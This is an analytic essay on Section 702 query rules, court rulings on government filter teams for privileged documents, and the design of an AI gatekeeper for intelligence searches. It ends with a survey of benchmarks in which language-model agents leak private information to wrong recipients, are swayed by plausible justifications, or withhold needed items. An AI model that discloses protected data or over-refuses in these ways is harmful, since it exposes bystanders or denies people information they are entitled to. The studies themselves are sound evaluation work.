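An agency that can justify thousands of queries at once does not need to redefine a query. The government takes this approach in defending the NSA's automatic use of Executive Order 12333 identifiers to search Section 702 data. The order's broader definition of foreign intelligence includes information about the "activities" of foreign persons. Read literally, this covers even routine activities, such as a foreign arms broker's visits to the dentist.

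In October 2024, the government told the FISC that suspending these searches would badly damage the NSA's reporting, while it was still trying to establish whether they were lawful. This kind of argument gets stronger the longer an agency allows an improper search method, because analysts come to depend on it.

The government later argued that internal policies keep the NSA's targeting within the statute's narrower definition. That argument satisfies at most the first part of the three-part query standard, which concerns purpose. It does not show that anyone had specific facts suggesting a particular search would find foreign intelligence, or that the search was reasonably narrow. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court ordered the government to explain by 1 May 2025 how its policies satisfied all three parts. It also asked whether Americans' identifiers could end up among the search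 terms.

An operator could put the same kind of pressure on an AI gatekeeper by asking for standing approvals. If the gatekeeper approved every address in every open arms-trafficking case in advance, it would still log each search but would no longer judge each one individually.

### Whether a machine that reads a message invades privacy

The FISC held that machine sorting intrudes less than human review but did not explain why. The Texas Law Review note tries to explain it with a theory of human observability. On this view, information cannot harm anyone's privacy while it stays inside an automated system, because people cannot see it there. Legal scrutiny should begin when the system makes something observable to people. A message on a screen would count, and so would an American's appearance on a no-fly list, even if no official ever read the messages that led to it. A court applying that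 scrutiny could still find the search reasonable.

A practical advantage of this theory is that courts would not have to understand how a model reached its answer, because they could look at what went into the system and what came out. The theory also fits the way databases work and avoids treating every spam filter as an official reading someone's mail.

The theory deals less well with what might happen later. Before software could read, most people in a database were protected because reading millions of messages took so much labour. Once a model has read and rated every message, an official can expose the ratings by changing one setting. People may also write more guardedly if they know that a machine reads everything and that its operator decides what it discloses. The theory doesn't account for that effect until the machine discloses some information.

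The note also concludes that AI probably cannot run Section 702 queries by itself, because it would need to give a factual reason before it saw the protected data. That seems doubtful, since a current model could write a specific reason from the FBI's case file without accessing the Section 702 database. The reason could still be false or inadequate.

### Searching by meaning

Just Security's *AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance*, published in July 2026, argues that a language model with access to everyone's messages can get around limits on reading particular Americans' messages. If asked who is organising a protest, the model can pick out someone whose messages never contain the word "protest", without anyone entering that person's name. It can also write and refine its own search terms.

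Search by meaning works by turning text into numbers. The software converts each message into a long list of numbers called an embedding, and messages with similar meanings get similar lists. It converts the analyst's question in the same way and looks for the closest matches. A common measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between two lists, a and b:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) ÷ (|a| × |b|).

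The similarity score is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. The question "Who can get trucks past the checkpoints?" becomes (0.9, 0.4). The aid worker's email saying "our drivers know the soldiers on the north road" becomes (0.8, 0.5), and her email about tents becomes (0.1, 0.9). The first email scores 0.99 and the second 0.50, so the search returns the email about the drivers, although it shares no important word with the question.

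The analyst's question is still a query, so she needs a foreign intelligence purpose and a factual basis. But it contains nothing likely to identify a particular American, so it is not a US-person query. She therefore sees the aid worker's email without having to write down her reason in advance or get a lawyer's approval, and the search falls outside the full audit.

A keyword search for "checkpoint" can also turn up an American nobody had named, so the problem partly predates AI models. Models make it worse because they can find a specific person from a description. "The American who runs supplies to the northern clinic" might identify the aid worker as surely as her address does, and on a fair reading it would count as a US-person term. Vaguer descriptions are harder to classify, and an auditor with a list of search terms would struggle to tell which were meant to find an American.

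The observability theory would not justify any of this, because the email became observable when it reached the screen. The gap is in the query rules, which depend on what the analyst asks for, not on whom the search finds. Elizabeth Goitein of the Brennan Center told The American Prospect that Congress should redefine "query" to cover any search meant to find or access Americans' information, "no matter where it lives or how it's retrieved". Her definition would cover the drop-down menu but probably not the question about trucks, because the analyst was not looking for an American.

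An AI gatekeeper could instead hold back any message involving an American until the analyst had justified seeing it. This would protect the aid worker no matter how the analyst found her. It would also slow many routine searches, since plenty of targets write to Americans.

### Masking and deletion

Language models may also weaken the protections that apply after a search. An official who wants to know the name of an American masked in a report has to request it, and the request leaves a record. Just Security warns that a model with access to a set of reports could work out the name without any such request, by combining details that might include a clinic in one report, a broken-down truck in another, and a flight home for a funeral in a third. The warning is based on studies of re-identification in other kinds of data, since there is no public test on intelligence reports.

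An AI gatekeeper that masks each message separately could therefore expose the aid worker over several months without making an obvious mistake. To prevent this, it would need to track what it had already released about her, and someone would have to control which other models could read its output.

The five-year deletion rule assumes that staff can review only a small part of what an agency collects. A senior official can approve keeping the rest for its intelligence value, but Just Security points out that a model could write justifications faster than any official could check them. Analysts might also mark more messages as potentially useful, hoping a model will later find a connection they missed. These are predictions, and the article does not show that agencies use models this way.

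The FBI's deletion software could treat automatic markings as human review, and an AI gatekeeper could create a similar problem. It would read large numbers of messages to decide which to withhold. If that reading counted as a review, messages it judged irrelevant could stay in the database for years after they should have been deleted. The rules would have to specify that a machine's reading does not extend the deletion deadline.

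### The Hasbajrami rulings

Courts also disagree about whether searching data the government already holds is a separate search under the Fourth Amendment, which prohibits unreasonable searches. The Congressional Research Service's *United States v. Hasbajrami and the Warrant Requirement* (2026) describes the history of the leading case, which concerns a permanent US resident. Officers arrested Hasbajrami in September 2011 as he tried to board a flight to Turkey on his way to Pakistan. He pleaded guilty to attempting to support terrorists and received a 15-year sentence. While he was in prison, the government revealed that some of its evidence derived from Section 702 surveillance. The trial court let him withdraw his plea but refused to exclude the evidence, so he pleaded guilty again and appealed.

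In 2019 the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, held that the government had not needed a warrant to collect Americans' emails with lawfully targeted foreigners. But it said that searching the stored emails for information about an American was "a separate Fourth Amendment event" and had to be reasonable in itself. It compared the stored emails to mobile phones, which police may seize during an arrest but generally may not search without a warrant. The court knew too little about the searches in this case to judge them, so it sent the case back to the lower court.

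The trial court ruled in early 2025 that such searches normally require a warrant. A foreign intelligence exception applies when the purpose goes beyond ordinary law enforcement and getting a warrant would probably delay urgent work. The government met the first condition but failed the second because its agents had searched over many months without any emergency. The court still allowed the evidence because the agents in 2011 had followed court-approved rules in good faith. The Second Circuit heard a second appeal on 28 April 2026, according to the ACLU (2026).

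The FISC disagrees with the trial court. It held in 2024 that searching for an American does not need separate constitutional review, because the rules on targeting, searching and passing on data make the programme reasonable as a whole. The Congressional Research Service explained that if the Second Circuit sided with the trial court, the FISC would still let agencies search without a warrant, but federal trial courts in that circuit could exclude the results from criminal cases. Most people whose messages an analyst reads never face a trial, so they would gain little from having the results excluded.

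The Texas Law Review note sides with the FISC, arguing that a phone can contain almost everything about a person's life, while Section 702 data contains only messages collected for foreign intelligence. This distinction is fair for someone who once emailed a target about a used car, but weaker for the aid worker, who may have written to several targets for years about her work, her health and her colleagues. The FISC's approach also depends on agencies following the query rules, and staff who used the FBI's filter did so without the approvals and records those rules require.

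Neither side has had to decide when a search by an AI gatekeeper takes place. The trial court treated queries that returned no Section 702 data as harmless. An AI gatekeeper could produce a harder case, in which the database returns messages to the software but the software shows them to no one.

### What an AI gatekeeper may read before it decides

If an AI gatekeeper searched for the aid worker's messages and showed one to the analyst, the search would be a query under any of these views. The operator could not reasonably call the middle of that search "processing", because the FISC treats everything from the search term to the result as one act. The views differ on the three messages that the gatekeeper reads and withholds. Under the observability theory, the aid worker has lost nothing, because those messages never left the machine. Just Security's concern about giving a model access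 to everyone's messages applies to the withheld messages as much as to the one the analyst saw.

The most important design question is whether the gatekeeper reads the messages before it judges the request. The rules require a factual basis for expecting a search to find foreign intelligence. If the gatekeeper checked the messages first, it would not need to predict what a search would find, and the strength of the analyst's reasons would not matter. She could submit the name of every aid worker in the region and wait for the results.

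Even a very accurate gatekeeper would handle such requests badly. Suppose analysts submit the names of 100,000 Americans, 20 of whom have written something relevant. The gatekeeper catches 90% of these and wrongly releases messages from only 1% of the others. The analysts would then see messages from 18 relevant people and about 1,000 irrelevant ones, so about 98% of the people exposed would be irrelevant. This would be a serious intrusion even under the observability theory. That theory would not cover the other 99,000 or so people, whose messages a government system had read without any reason to suspect them.

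Refusals can also reveal information. If the gatekeeper reads the aid worker's messages before it decides on a request, the analyst learns from a refusal that the messages probably contain nothing about the arms trade, and from an approval that they probably contain something about it, before she has opened any of them.

Dividing the work into two stages would avoid much of this. In the first stage, the intermediary would judge the request using only the analyst's statement and the FBI's case file, and record its decision. In the second, it would open the messages solely to decide which parts to release. Some useful checks would have to be kept out of the first stage. For example, checking the Section 702 database to see whether the broker has ever written to the aid worker may itself be a US-person query that needs a reason first, because the legal definition of a query includes retrieving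 the records about messages. The first stage could safely rely on an email from the broker that was already in the case file.

The gatekeeper would also have to avoid retaining or using the messages it withheld. If it detected signs of customs fraud in the email about tents and alerted another team, that would be affirmative use of the message, which even the NSA's definition would not treat as processing. It is less clear whether training the gatekeeper on the messages would count as processing. An operator might call this organising data, but the trained model could later reproduce their contents for someone with no right to see them.

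People would still have to be involved at some points. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court noted in 2025 that a human analyst must review Section 702 information before the NSA sends it out, and ordered the government to promptly report any change to that requirement. An AI gatekeeper that sent a redacted message from the NSA to another agency without human review would break this rule unless the NSA changed the rule first.

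The gatekeeper's log should cover every message the software opens, whether or not the law currently calls this a query, because definitions can change years after the event. When the Justice Department decided that selecting a name from the FBI's menu had been a query all along, it needed a record of which names people had selected but had none.

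## Government filter teams that screen privileged documents

An AI gatekeeper run by an intelligence agency would read people's messages to keep most of them from the agency's analysts. American prosecutors have given people a similar job since at least the early 1990s. When agents seize papers or computers that may hold someone's confidential exchanges with a lawyer, government staff from outside the investigation, called a filter team or taint team, often go through everything first and remove what the investigators may not see. The team works for the side that wants the documents, as the gatekeeper would. The people whose documents it reads can go to court, so judges have examined several teams closely.

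### How a filter protocol works

Attorney-client privilege lets a client keep confidential communications with a lawyer secret, even from a court, so that clients can tell their lawyers everything. The work-product doctrine protects material that a lawyer prepares for litigation. Neither protection is absolute, and a client who uses a lawyer's help to commit a crime or fraud can lose both.

Protocols differ, but most follow roughly these steps:

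1. Agents seize the documents, often by copying whole phones and computers.
2. The filter team looks for material that may be privileged, either by reading or by searching for terms such as lawyers' names.
3. It sorts the documents into privileged, not privileged and doubtful.
4. It sends the documents it considers not privileged to the investigators.
5. It shows some or all of the rest to the privilege holder, usually the client, who can object to their release. A judge settles any dispute.

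If the filter team sends documents to investigators before the privilege holder has seen them, nobody outside the government can catch a privileged letter that the team wrongly marked as unprivileged. *DOJ Taint Teams Pose Privilege Risks For Defendants*, an article by the law firm Steptoe, points out that Justice Department manuals do not require prosecutors to let the holder check the documents marked for release. The manuals recommend sharing them with the holder only where this "will not impede or obstruct the investigation".

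### The mistake that nobody would notice

The leading criticism of filter teams comes from a dispute over the records of Venture, a bankrupt car-parts supplier. A federal grand jury, which decides whether to bring charges, demanded documents from the company's new managers. Some of the documents might have been privileged communications between the former owner, Larry Winget, and his own lawyers. The government proposed a filter team with at least one prosecutor from the office running the investigation and at least one postal inspector. Winget wanted his lawyers to review the documents instead.

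Judge Boggs wrote the Sixth Circuit's decision rejecting the filter team in *In re Grand Jury Subpoenas* (2006). He focused on false negatives, privileged documents that the team wrongly cleared, which would go straight to the grand jury without giving Winget a chance to object. If Winget's lawyers reviewed the documents first, they might claim privilege over too many, but the government would see a list of what they had withheld and could challenge it. Boggs compared the government's plan to leaving a fox in charge of a henhouse. He cited the prosecution of Manuel Noriega, Panama's former ruler, in which a filter team had given investigators tapes of conversations between Noriega and his lawyers.

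The court ordered a mixed procedure. A special master, an outsider the court appoints for a particular task, would search the documents for the names of Winget's lawyers and law firms. Documents without those names would go to the grand jury. Winget's lawyers would review the rest and explain each claim of privilege.

The ruling is narrower than the fox comparison suggests, because it concerned documents the company still had. Boggs accepted that a filter team can protect privilege once agents have seized files under a warrant, since somebody has to separate out the privileged files before investigators read them. Section 702 data is like those seized files because the agencies already hold it.

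### The Baltimore law firm

In June 2019, fifteen tax and drug agents spent six hours searching a Baltimore law firm. They were investigating one of its lawyers and a client, himself a lawyer, whom they suspected of helping drug dealers. They copied the lawyer's entire email account, which held 52,333 messages. Only 116 of those were to or from the client or contained the client's surname. Many of the others concerned unrelated clients, some of whom the same federal prosecutors' office was investigating or prosecuting.

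The filter team's prosecutors worked in the Greenbelt branch of that office, while the prosecutors on the case worked in the Baltimore branch. The team also included tax and drug agents, who could label documents as not privileged. Its prosecutors could then send those documents to the Baltimore prosecutors without asking the firm or a judge. The protocol also let the team ask the firm's clients directly to waive their privilege. If a client agreed, the team would not need to screen that client's files for privilege.

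Judge King's opinion for the Fourth Circuit in *In re Search Warrant Issued June 13, 2019* (2019) held that only a court can settle a privilege dispute, and that a judge may not delegate that task to the executive branch when it has an interest in the result. The magistrate judge had also approved the filter team too early, before anyone knew what agents would seize and after hearing only from the government. King pointed to a recent case in the same district in which a filter team had wrongly disclosed thousands of potentially privileged documents to prosecutors. The Fourth Circuit assigned the privilege review to the magistrate judge and told her to return everything unrelated to the client.

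The law firm objected during the search and again by letter three days later, but the government never answered the letter. The firm went to court ten days after the search, and the trial judge refused to stop the review. The appeals court halted it on 17 July, 29 days after the search. That order had lost much of its value because, by the government's account, the filter team had already "substantially reviewed and coded" the files. If a firm with more than twenty lawyers could not stop the review sooner, an ordinary person would probably do worse.

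Judge Rushing, concurring, noted that the trial judge had changed the protocol in July so that nothing could reach the prosecutors without the firm's consent or a court order. She added that the majority had not faulted that version. The Fourth Circuit may therefore accept a filter team that sorts documents but cannot release them. According to For the Defense, a defence lawyers' magazine, the lawyer whose files agents had seized was later acquitted at trial.

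### Hannah Natanson's devices

The Baltimore decision shaped a 2026 case about a journalist's sources. On 14 January the FBI searched the home of Hannah Natanson, a Washington Post reporter, while investigating a government contractor accused of illegally keeping defence secrets. Agents took six devices and reportedly told Natanson that she was not a target. A week later, the court barred the government from searching the devices until the court had settled the dispute, according to *In the matter of the search of the real property and premises* (Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, 2026). The committee filed a brief supporting Natanson.

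On 24 February Magistrate Judge William Porter refused to let a Justice Department filter team examine the Washington Post reporter's devices and said he would examine them himself. Free Speech Center's *Washington Post Reporter and Limits of Governmental Search of Electronic Devices* explains that he relied on the Baltimore decision's view of judges as neutral arbiters. He also had reason to distrust a filter team because much of the material came from confidential sources unrelated to the case, and the government has a long record of trying to find out who leaks to reporters. The Dissenter's *Judge Fails Washington Post Reporter Who Had Devices Seized By FBI* criticised him for stopping at judicial review.

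Prosecutors had also not mentioned the Privacy Protection Act, which restricts searches of journalists' material, when they sought the original warrant, which Porter approved. He wrote that the omission "seriously undermined the Court's confidence in the government's disclosures" (quoted in U.S. Press Freedom Tracker, 2026). An AI gatekeeper reading an analyst's request would be in a similar position. It could check whether the stated facts met the standard, but it would also need to look for facts and rules the analyst had left out.

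The Justice Department challenged the ruling, but District Judge Anthony Trenga upheld it on 4 May. He concluded that the Privacy Protection Act barred the government from searching the protected material in this case, which made the question of who should run the filter secondary for that material.

### A filter team that goes second

Courts have also upheld filter teams, most clearly in a case involving the Optima companies, whose Miami offices the FBI searched in August 2020 during a money-laundering investigation. The first protocol required the filter team to set aside messages to or from attorneys. The companies objected that this would miss lawyers' notes and messages between employees relaying a lawyer's advice. A magistrate judge agreed that the rule was too narrow and reversed the order of review.

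Under the new protocol, the companies had 45 days from receiving each batch to release the documents that were not privileged and list those they wanted to withhold. The filter team could read the listed documents and challenge the privilege claims, but could give a document to investigators only if the companies agreed or the court overruled the claim. The team's members had to come from outside the investigating office and could not share an immediate supervisor with the investigators.

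The companies still appealed, because they did not want any government employee to read a document they had listed as privileged before a judge had ruled on it. The Eleventh Circuit rejected this argument in *In re Sealed Search Warrant* (2021) and said the question was "not even close". It listed eight other federal appeals courts that had, in some cases, approved filter teams or at least declined to criticise them. It also said that privileged documents could not reach investigators by mistake under the new protocol. That is slightly too strong, since the companies' own lawyers could overlook one, but the government would not be responsible for that mistake.

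The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Georgia later followed the Eleventh Circuit's reasoning but still found the government's proposed filter team protocol insufficient in *In the Matter of the Search of Information Associated with Redacted* (2021).

### A hundred privileged documents reach the prosecutors

*United States v. Esformes* shows how a filter can fail even when agents from outside the investigation run it. Philip Esformes owned medical facilities in the Miami area, and the FBI searched one of them for evidence of healthcare fraud. The government knew that a lawyer who worked with him had an office there, and a member of his defence team warned the agents about privileged papers. The government had chosen outside agents for the search, but it later admitted that they had not received enough instruction on how to recognise or handle privileged material.

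In *United States of America v. Philip Esformes*, Chief Judge Pryor (2023) recounts that the agents passed at least a hundred privileged documents to the prosecution team. Prosecutors began reading the files before anyone had confirmed that they were safe to read. More than four months after the search, one prosecutor found a memorandum with a law firm's name at the top but did not consult the defence or the court. Prosecutors also used privileged documents to try to persuade the lawyer to cooperate, and questioned the lawyer's assistant about the documents.

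The trial judge found that the prosecutors' "myopic view of Ginsparg as a criminal and not an attorney" had made them less able to see that his papers might be privileged. An AI gatekeeper could make the same mistake if it relied on the investigators' case file for its descriptions of people. If the aid worker were listed there as a suspected supplier, the gatekeeper might treat an ordinary message about trucks as evidence.

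The court held nine days of hearings to establish what had happened, according to the *Order on Government's Objections* from the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida. A magistrate judge found misconduct and bad faith. The district judge accepted the finding of misconduct but not of bad faith, and mentioned that a bad-faith finding could damage the prosecutors' careers. Esformes asked the court to dismiss the charges or remove the prosecutors. The court only barred the prosecutors from using the privileged material at trial, and a jury convicted Esformes on 20 counts.

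The Eleventh Circuit upheld this remedy because Esformes had not shown that the intrusion still harmed his defence. The government made the same argument to the Supreme Court in Prelogar, Argentieri and colleagues' *Brief for the United States in Opposition*, and stressed that the trial court had found the intrusion unintentional. The remedy is a weak deterrent because the government had told the trial court that it did not plan to use some of the disputed material in its main case anyway.

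### Why prosecutors want filter teams

Prosecutors' best argument for filter teams is that other methods take too long. In the Optima case, they said that letting the companies review their own files would halt the investigation. Suspects do benefit from delay, and Boggs took the concern seriously enough to remind Winget and his companies that the trial court could set deadlines and punish them or their lawyers for missing them.

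Secrecy is another reason. In Baltimore, the government said that giving the firm its search terms would have revealed what it was looking for, and that keyword searches could miss relevant emails. Both points are reasonable. A search for a client's surname, for example, will not find an email that calls him "our friend". The court was less persuaded that the filter team needed to read unrelated emails for "context", since that would let the team read material the government had no probable cause to seize.

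Prosecutors also have a selfish reason to be careful, as Sabin argues in an article for the Sedona Conference, a legal research institute. If privileged material leaks, a court may hold long hearings on whether it tainted the prosecution's evidence, which shifts attention from the defendant's guilt to the prosecutors' conduct. This risk probably makes many prosecutors cautious, but only when they expect someone to discover a leak.

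Security concerns can make judges more willing to trust the government. Later in 2006, after several suicides in custody, another court approved a filter team to review detainees' papers, despite the Sixth Circuit's criticism of such teams. WilmerHale's *Privilege Standing Committee Update* explains that the court deferred to the officials running the prison. An intelligence agency that asked to run its own gatekeeper could expect similar deference.

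### Who should review first

The main alternatives to a filter team each solve one problem and create another.

| First reviewer | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Filter team | Investigators get documents quickly and reveal little | Outsiders may never see what it wrongly clears |
| Judge | No stake in the investigation | Large seizures take up a lot of court time |
| Special master | No stake in the investigation, and free to concentrate on one case | Somebody has to pay, and a judge has to supervise |
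| Privilege holder | Knows which people and conversations matter | May delay or claim too much |

The 2018 search of the offices of Michael Cohen, then a New York lawyer, shows that a court can replace a filter team with a neutral reviewer before the team reads any documents. The court held a hearing four days after the search, when the team had not yet read anything. Lawyers for Cohen and his main client objected to the filter team, and the judge appointed a special master instead.

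Podgor and Metcalf (2023) compared the Cohen case with those of two other well-known lawyers, Michael Avenatti and Rudy Giuliani. They found that the approach varied from case to case and that the government largely controlled it. Avenatti's trial ended in a mistrial in August 2021 because of what the law firm BCLP describes as an apparent mistake by the filter team.

Under both the protocol that the Eleventh Circuit upheld and the one that the Fourth Circuit left in place, a filter team may sort documents and argue about them, but someone outside the government must approve before a disputed document reaches investigators. A comparable AI gatekeeper would recommend that the analyst see the aid worker's email, and a judge or another outsider would decide whether to release it.

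### What software would change

The filter teams in these cases were people, and the only software a court included in its remedy was Boggs's search for lawyers' names. A language model could improve on a word search in some respects, for example by recognising legal advice that one employee had passed to another, which the first Optima protocol would have missed. But privilege also depends on facts outside the document, such as whether someone was acting as a lawyer at the time, and somebody would have to give the model those facts.

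A single accuracy figure is little help in judging whether such a model is safe. A program that labelled every email in the Baltimore account as unrelated to the client would be about 99.8% accurate on the firm's surname test, but useless because it would find none of the client's emails. Boggs was concerned about how many privileged documents the filter misses. If 5,200 of 52,000 emails were privileged and the model caught 98% of those, it would still release 104 privileged emails, about as many as prosecutors are known to have received in the Esformes case.

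A spot check could miss this. If an auditor read 500 of the roughly 46,900 released emails at random, she would have about a one-in-three chance of finding no privileged ones. If she instead planted 500 realistic privileged emails among the original emails, about ten would get through the filter, and she would almost certainly discover the problem.

Software has one advantage over a filter team. King worried that drug and tax agents who saw evidence of unrelated crimes would find it hard to keep it from their superiors, and that nothing could make them forget it. An AI gatekeeper could delete what it had read, if its operator set it up to do so.

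### When nobody can object

Published rulings cannot show how often filter teams fail, just as the records of automatic gates cannot show how often those gates fail. Courts rarely write opinions about filter teams that work well or about leaks that nobody notices. The Esformes leak continued for months before a prosecutor noticed a letterhead, and many privileged notes have no letterhead, which makes similar leaks harder to detect.

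The disputes over Winget, the Baltimore firm, Optima, Esformes and Natanson reached judges because someone knew that the government had the documents or was about to get them. The aid worker has no such warning, so she cannot object. Excluding evidence from a trial would not help her either if prosecutors never charged her. The Eleventh Circuit made the same point about the Optima companies and added that exclusion does not undo the invasion of privacy.

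With nobody to speak for the aid worker, almost all complaints about an AI gatekeeper would come from analysts. Suppose it wrongly refuses 50 requests in a year and wrongly approves another 50. Analysts might report 40 of the refusals, but the people affected by the approvals would report none. If engineers fixed only the reported errors, they would gradually make the gatekeeper more lenient, even if nobody had asked them to.

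The Baltimore ruling doesn't directly apply to Section 702 searches, because judges have the final say on privilege, whereas Congress has let the agencies approve most of these searches themselves. But the Fourth Circuit's complaint about timing is still relevant, because the FISC also approves the search procedures each year before anyone knows which Americans' messages the agencies will find.

The government could appoint a security-cleared lawyer to object on behalf of the people in the database. The lawyer would need to see the request, the supporting facts and the messages the gatekeeper proposed to release, and be able to stop the release before the analyst read them. She would know much less than a real privilege holder. The Baltimore firm could explain who its clients were, but a lawyer standing in for the aid worker might not realise that "the colonel" in the aid worker's emails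 was her dog. The workload looks manageable. The FBI's official count for 2025 works out at about 30 US-person query terms per working day, although that count is incomplete and faster approvals could lead to more queries. The lawyer's independence would depend on who could appoint and dismiss her.

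## Experiments on language models that decide who sees what

Nobody appears to have published how often a language model gatekeeper makes the wrong decision about intelligence searches, but researchers have tested models as office assistants, phone-permission managers and database guards. In each role, a model can make a wrongful release, which gives someone information that the rules forbid, or a wrongful refusal, which withholds information they should have had. A useful test has to report the rates of both errors, because a model that refuses everything never releases anything wrongly.

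### Contextual integrity

Most of the tests draw on contextual integrity, a theory of privacy that Helen Nissenbaum published in 2004. It holds that sharing information is proper when it fits the norms of the setting. For example, a patient expects her doctor to send her test results to a specialist but not to her employer.

*A Generative Model of Contextual Integrity* (Ebead, Formanek and Leibo, 2026) describes each flow of information by its sender, subject, recipient, information type and "transmission principle" (the condition that makes sharing appropriate). In the aid worker's case, the agency sends her email about checkpoints to the analyst, and the three-part query standard is the transmission principle. If the recipient were a colleague working on an unrelated fraud case, sharing the same email would be inappropriate.

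The theory fits surveillance less well than medicine, where patients and doctors mostly agree on what a doctor may pass on. The aid worker did not expect a government to read her emails to the broker, and the two sides of the warrant dispute disagree about whether the law should let an analyst read them. A test can show whether a model applies a given norm, but not whether the norm is good.

People disagree about privacy in everyday cases too. *LLM-as-a-Judge for Privacy Evaluation?* (2025) describes a survey in which 677 people rated how private various texts were. Their overall agreement score was 0.39, where 1 means perfect agreement. This makes any accuracy figure hard to interpret, because a model that matches one careful reviewer will often contradict another.

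### Office assistants that reveal too much

The early benchmarks date from 2024. ConfAIde tested how models judged privacy in questions and tasks. PrivacyLens gave them 493 everyday cases in which an assistant used tools on someone's behalf. AirGapAgent, a defence, gave an assistant only the data its task required before it dealt with outsiders. The models in these studies are long out of date, and each PrivacyLens case followed a fixed script with a single piece of private context.

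*CI-Work* (Fu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) uses a more realistic task, in which a model writes to a colleague, manager or outside contact using what it finds in a user's emails, chats and meeting notes. Each of the 125 cases contains four items the recipient needs and four the recipient should not get. The nine models disclosed at least one forbidden item in 15.8% to 50.9% of cases and left out 4% to 47% of the needed items. DeepSeek-R1 disclosed forbidden items least often but also left out the most needed items, so its low disclosure rate may mainly reflect how little it passed on.

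When users told GPT-5 to be thorough, or listed places to look without first checking them for sensitive material, it released more of what it should have withheld and less of what the recipient needed. Listing places to look nearly doubled its rate of wrongful release, which was originally 28% of cases. An analyst trying to be helpful could easily write such a request.

Warning GPT-5 to protect sensitive information cut its wrongful releases from 28% to 21% of cases, but the share of needed items it left out rose from 7% to 19%. The tested models also leaked more to users' superiors than to their subordinates, which is worrying for a gatekeeper that would handle requests from senior officials. Another model scored the results and agreed with human labels 83% to 91% of the time, so some of the apparent leaks may be scoring errors.

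Newer models still leak sensitive information. *AgentCIScope* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 AI agents on 936 tasks in working copies of applications such as Gmail, Slack and Google Docs. In one task, a human resources employee asked for an update on a job candidate, and an agent built on GPT-6 Astra also sent the hiring manager a sensitive background-check record. Leak rates ranged from 32.5% of tasks for an agent using Claude Opus 5 to 94.4% for one using Gemini 3.8 Flash. The agents completed 94% to 99% of the tasks, so a high completion rate did not prevent leaks.

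These rates probably overstate how often a gatekeeper would leak. Guo and colleagues kept only tasks that had already caused a different agent to leak, and they did not show the tested agents the privacy rules. An operator would presumably put those rules in the gatekeeper's instructions.

The leak rates for each type of information are more useful than the overall rates. On average, the agents leaked 17% of credit-card details and 29% of Social Security numbers, but 77% of booking details and 85% of personal preferences. The aid worker's emails would contain far more everyday details, such as her flight home or the colleague she would rather not travel with, than card or Social Security numbers. These details could also identify her even though her name is masked.

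The leak rate also depended on the software around the model. Claude Opus 5 leaked in 32.5% of tasks with one agent framework and 43.6% with another. Auditors would therefore have to test the whole gatekeeper, not just the underlying model.

### A real need and the wrong person

Ebead and colleagues had pairs of models act out conversations in which one character held private information and the other tried to get it. The holder, played by Gemini 2.5 Flash in the basic version, never shared the information when nothing in the situation called for it, and always shared it with someone entitled to it. The failures came when someone other than the person asking needed the information.

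In one case, a billing office needed a student's bank details to pay her a refund. A fellow student asked for the details instead, and in some conversations the character who held them handed them over. This happened whether the instructions simply stated the need, cited the refund rules or stressed that the refund could not go ahead without the details. All four models that played the characters disclosed information to the wrong person in some situations of this kind. Giving the holder a sceptical personality reduced sharing, but sceptical holders sometimes kept refusing people who were entitled to the information.

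An analyst who cites the arms-broker investigation without working on it would be like the fellow student. Her written reason could be accurate in every detail, because the investigation is real and someone at the FBI may well need the aid worker's email. Ordinary software should check whether she is assigned to the case before the model reads her request.

### Models that grant or deny access

A gatekeeper first has to decide whether to grant a request at all, whereas an office assistant decides what to include in a message. In *Can LLMs Make (Personalized) Access Control Decisions?*, Groschupp, Lain and colleagues (2025) tested how language models decide whether to grant requests for smartphone permissions. They collected 14,682 decisions from 307 people about whether apps should get access to resources such as the phone's location, camera or contacts, and had six models judge the same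 requests.

The researchers set a correct answer for twelve of the requests. All six models approved the six requests in which the app clearly needed access to do what the user had just asked. In the other six, the app clearly did not need access. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 refused all of these, GPT-4o and Mistral Medium 3 each refused five, and Grok 3 and DeepSeek-V3 each refused only three. Plausible justifications swayed some of the models. For example, a booking app might seem to need the user's location because it is a location-based service, even when it does not.

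The people did worse than most of the models, approving 45% of the unnecessary requests and refusing 8% of the necessary ones. A version of GPT-4o that also had each user's stated preferences approved about 13% of the unnecessary requests and refused about 1% of the necessary ones.

That result is encouraging for an AI gatekeeper, but phone users clicking through dozens of permissions for well-known apps are a weak comparison for FBI lawyers. The researchers also assumed that no app would try to trick the model. But an analyst requesting surveillance data writes her own justification and may have spent months learning what gets approved.

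A gatekeeper could pass doubtful requests to a person, but only if the model's confidence were reliably lower on those requests. GPT-4o was more confident when more participants agreed with its decision, with a correlation of 0.51. GPT-4.1 showed no such relationship, although it did better on the clear cases. The operator would have to test for this relationship in whichever model it used, and again after an upgrade.

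*Role-Conditioned Refusals* (Klisura, Khoury and colleagues, 2025) tested something closer to a database gatekeeper. The researchers wrote rules for 233 databases that let different users see different tables and columns, then asked four models to answer questions only when the rules allowed it. In the best general arrangement, one model wrote the database search and another checked it against the rules. The checkers refused 84% to 95% of improper requests, but 9% to 23% of their refusals were wrong.

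Separating the two jobs often helped a lot. On one set of databases, Llama 3.1 caught 58% of improper requests when it did both jobs at once and 88% when it had a separate checking step. But adding a few worked examples to the instructions lowered the catch rate in seven of eight comparisons, in one case from 95% to 62%. These are small or old models and newer ones may not have this problem, but an operator who added sample decisions to clarify the rules could unintentionally weaken the gatekeeper. Longer and more complex policies also made every system less reliable, and the rules for Section 702 data fill many pages.

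A short conventional program, with no language model, produced the correct answers for this experiment by comparing each search with the permissions, so its answers were right by definition. *Privacy Conductor* (2026) describes a similar conventional program that controls access to documents. It checks the requester's role and assignments in a fixed order, stops at the first failure and returns the rule that produced the decision. An AI gatekeeper should use such a program wherever the rules are exact, and keep the model for questions like whether a message makes foreign intelligence "reasonably likely".

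*Role-Aware Language Models for Secure and Contextualized Access Control in Organizations* (Almheiri and colleagues, 2025), also included in the table, trained small models to act as gatekeepers in an invented organisation. The studies measured errors differently, so their error rates cannot be ranked against each other.

| Study | Task | Models and sample | Wrongful release | Wrongful refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
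| Fu and colleagues | Write work messages | 9 models, 125 cases | 15.8–50.9% of cases | 4–47% of needed items left out |
| Guo and colleagues | Complete office tasks | 12 agents, 936 tasks | 32.5–94.4% of tasks | No direct measure; 1–6% of tasks not completed |
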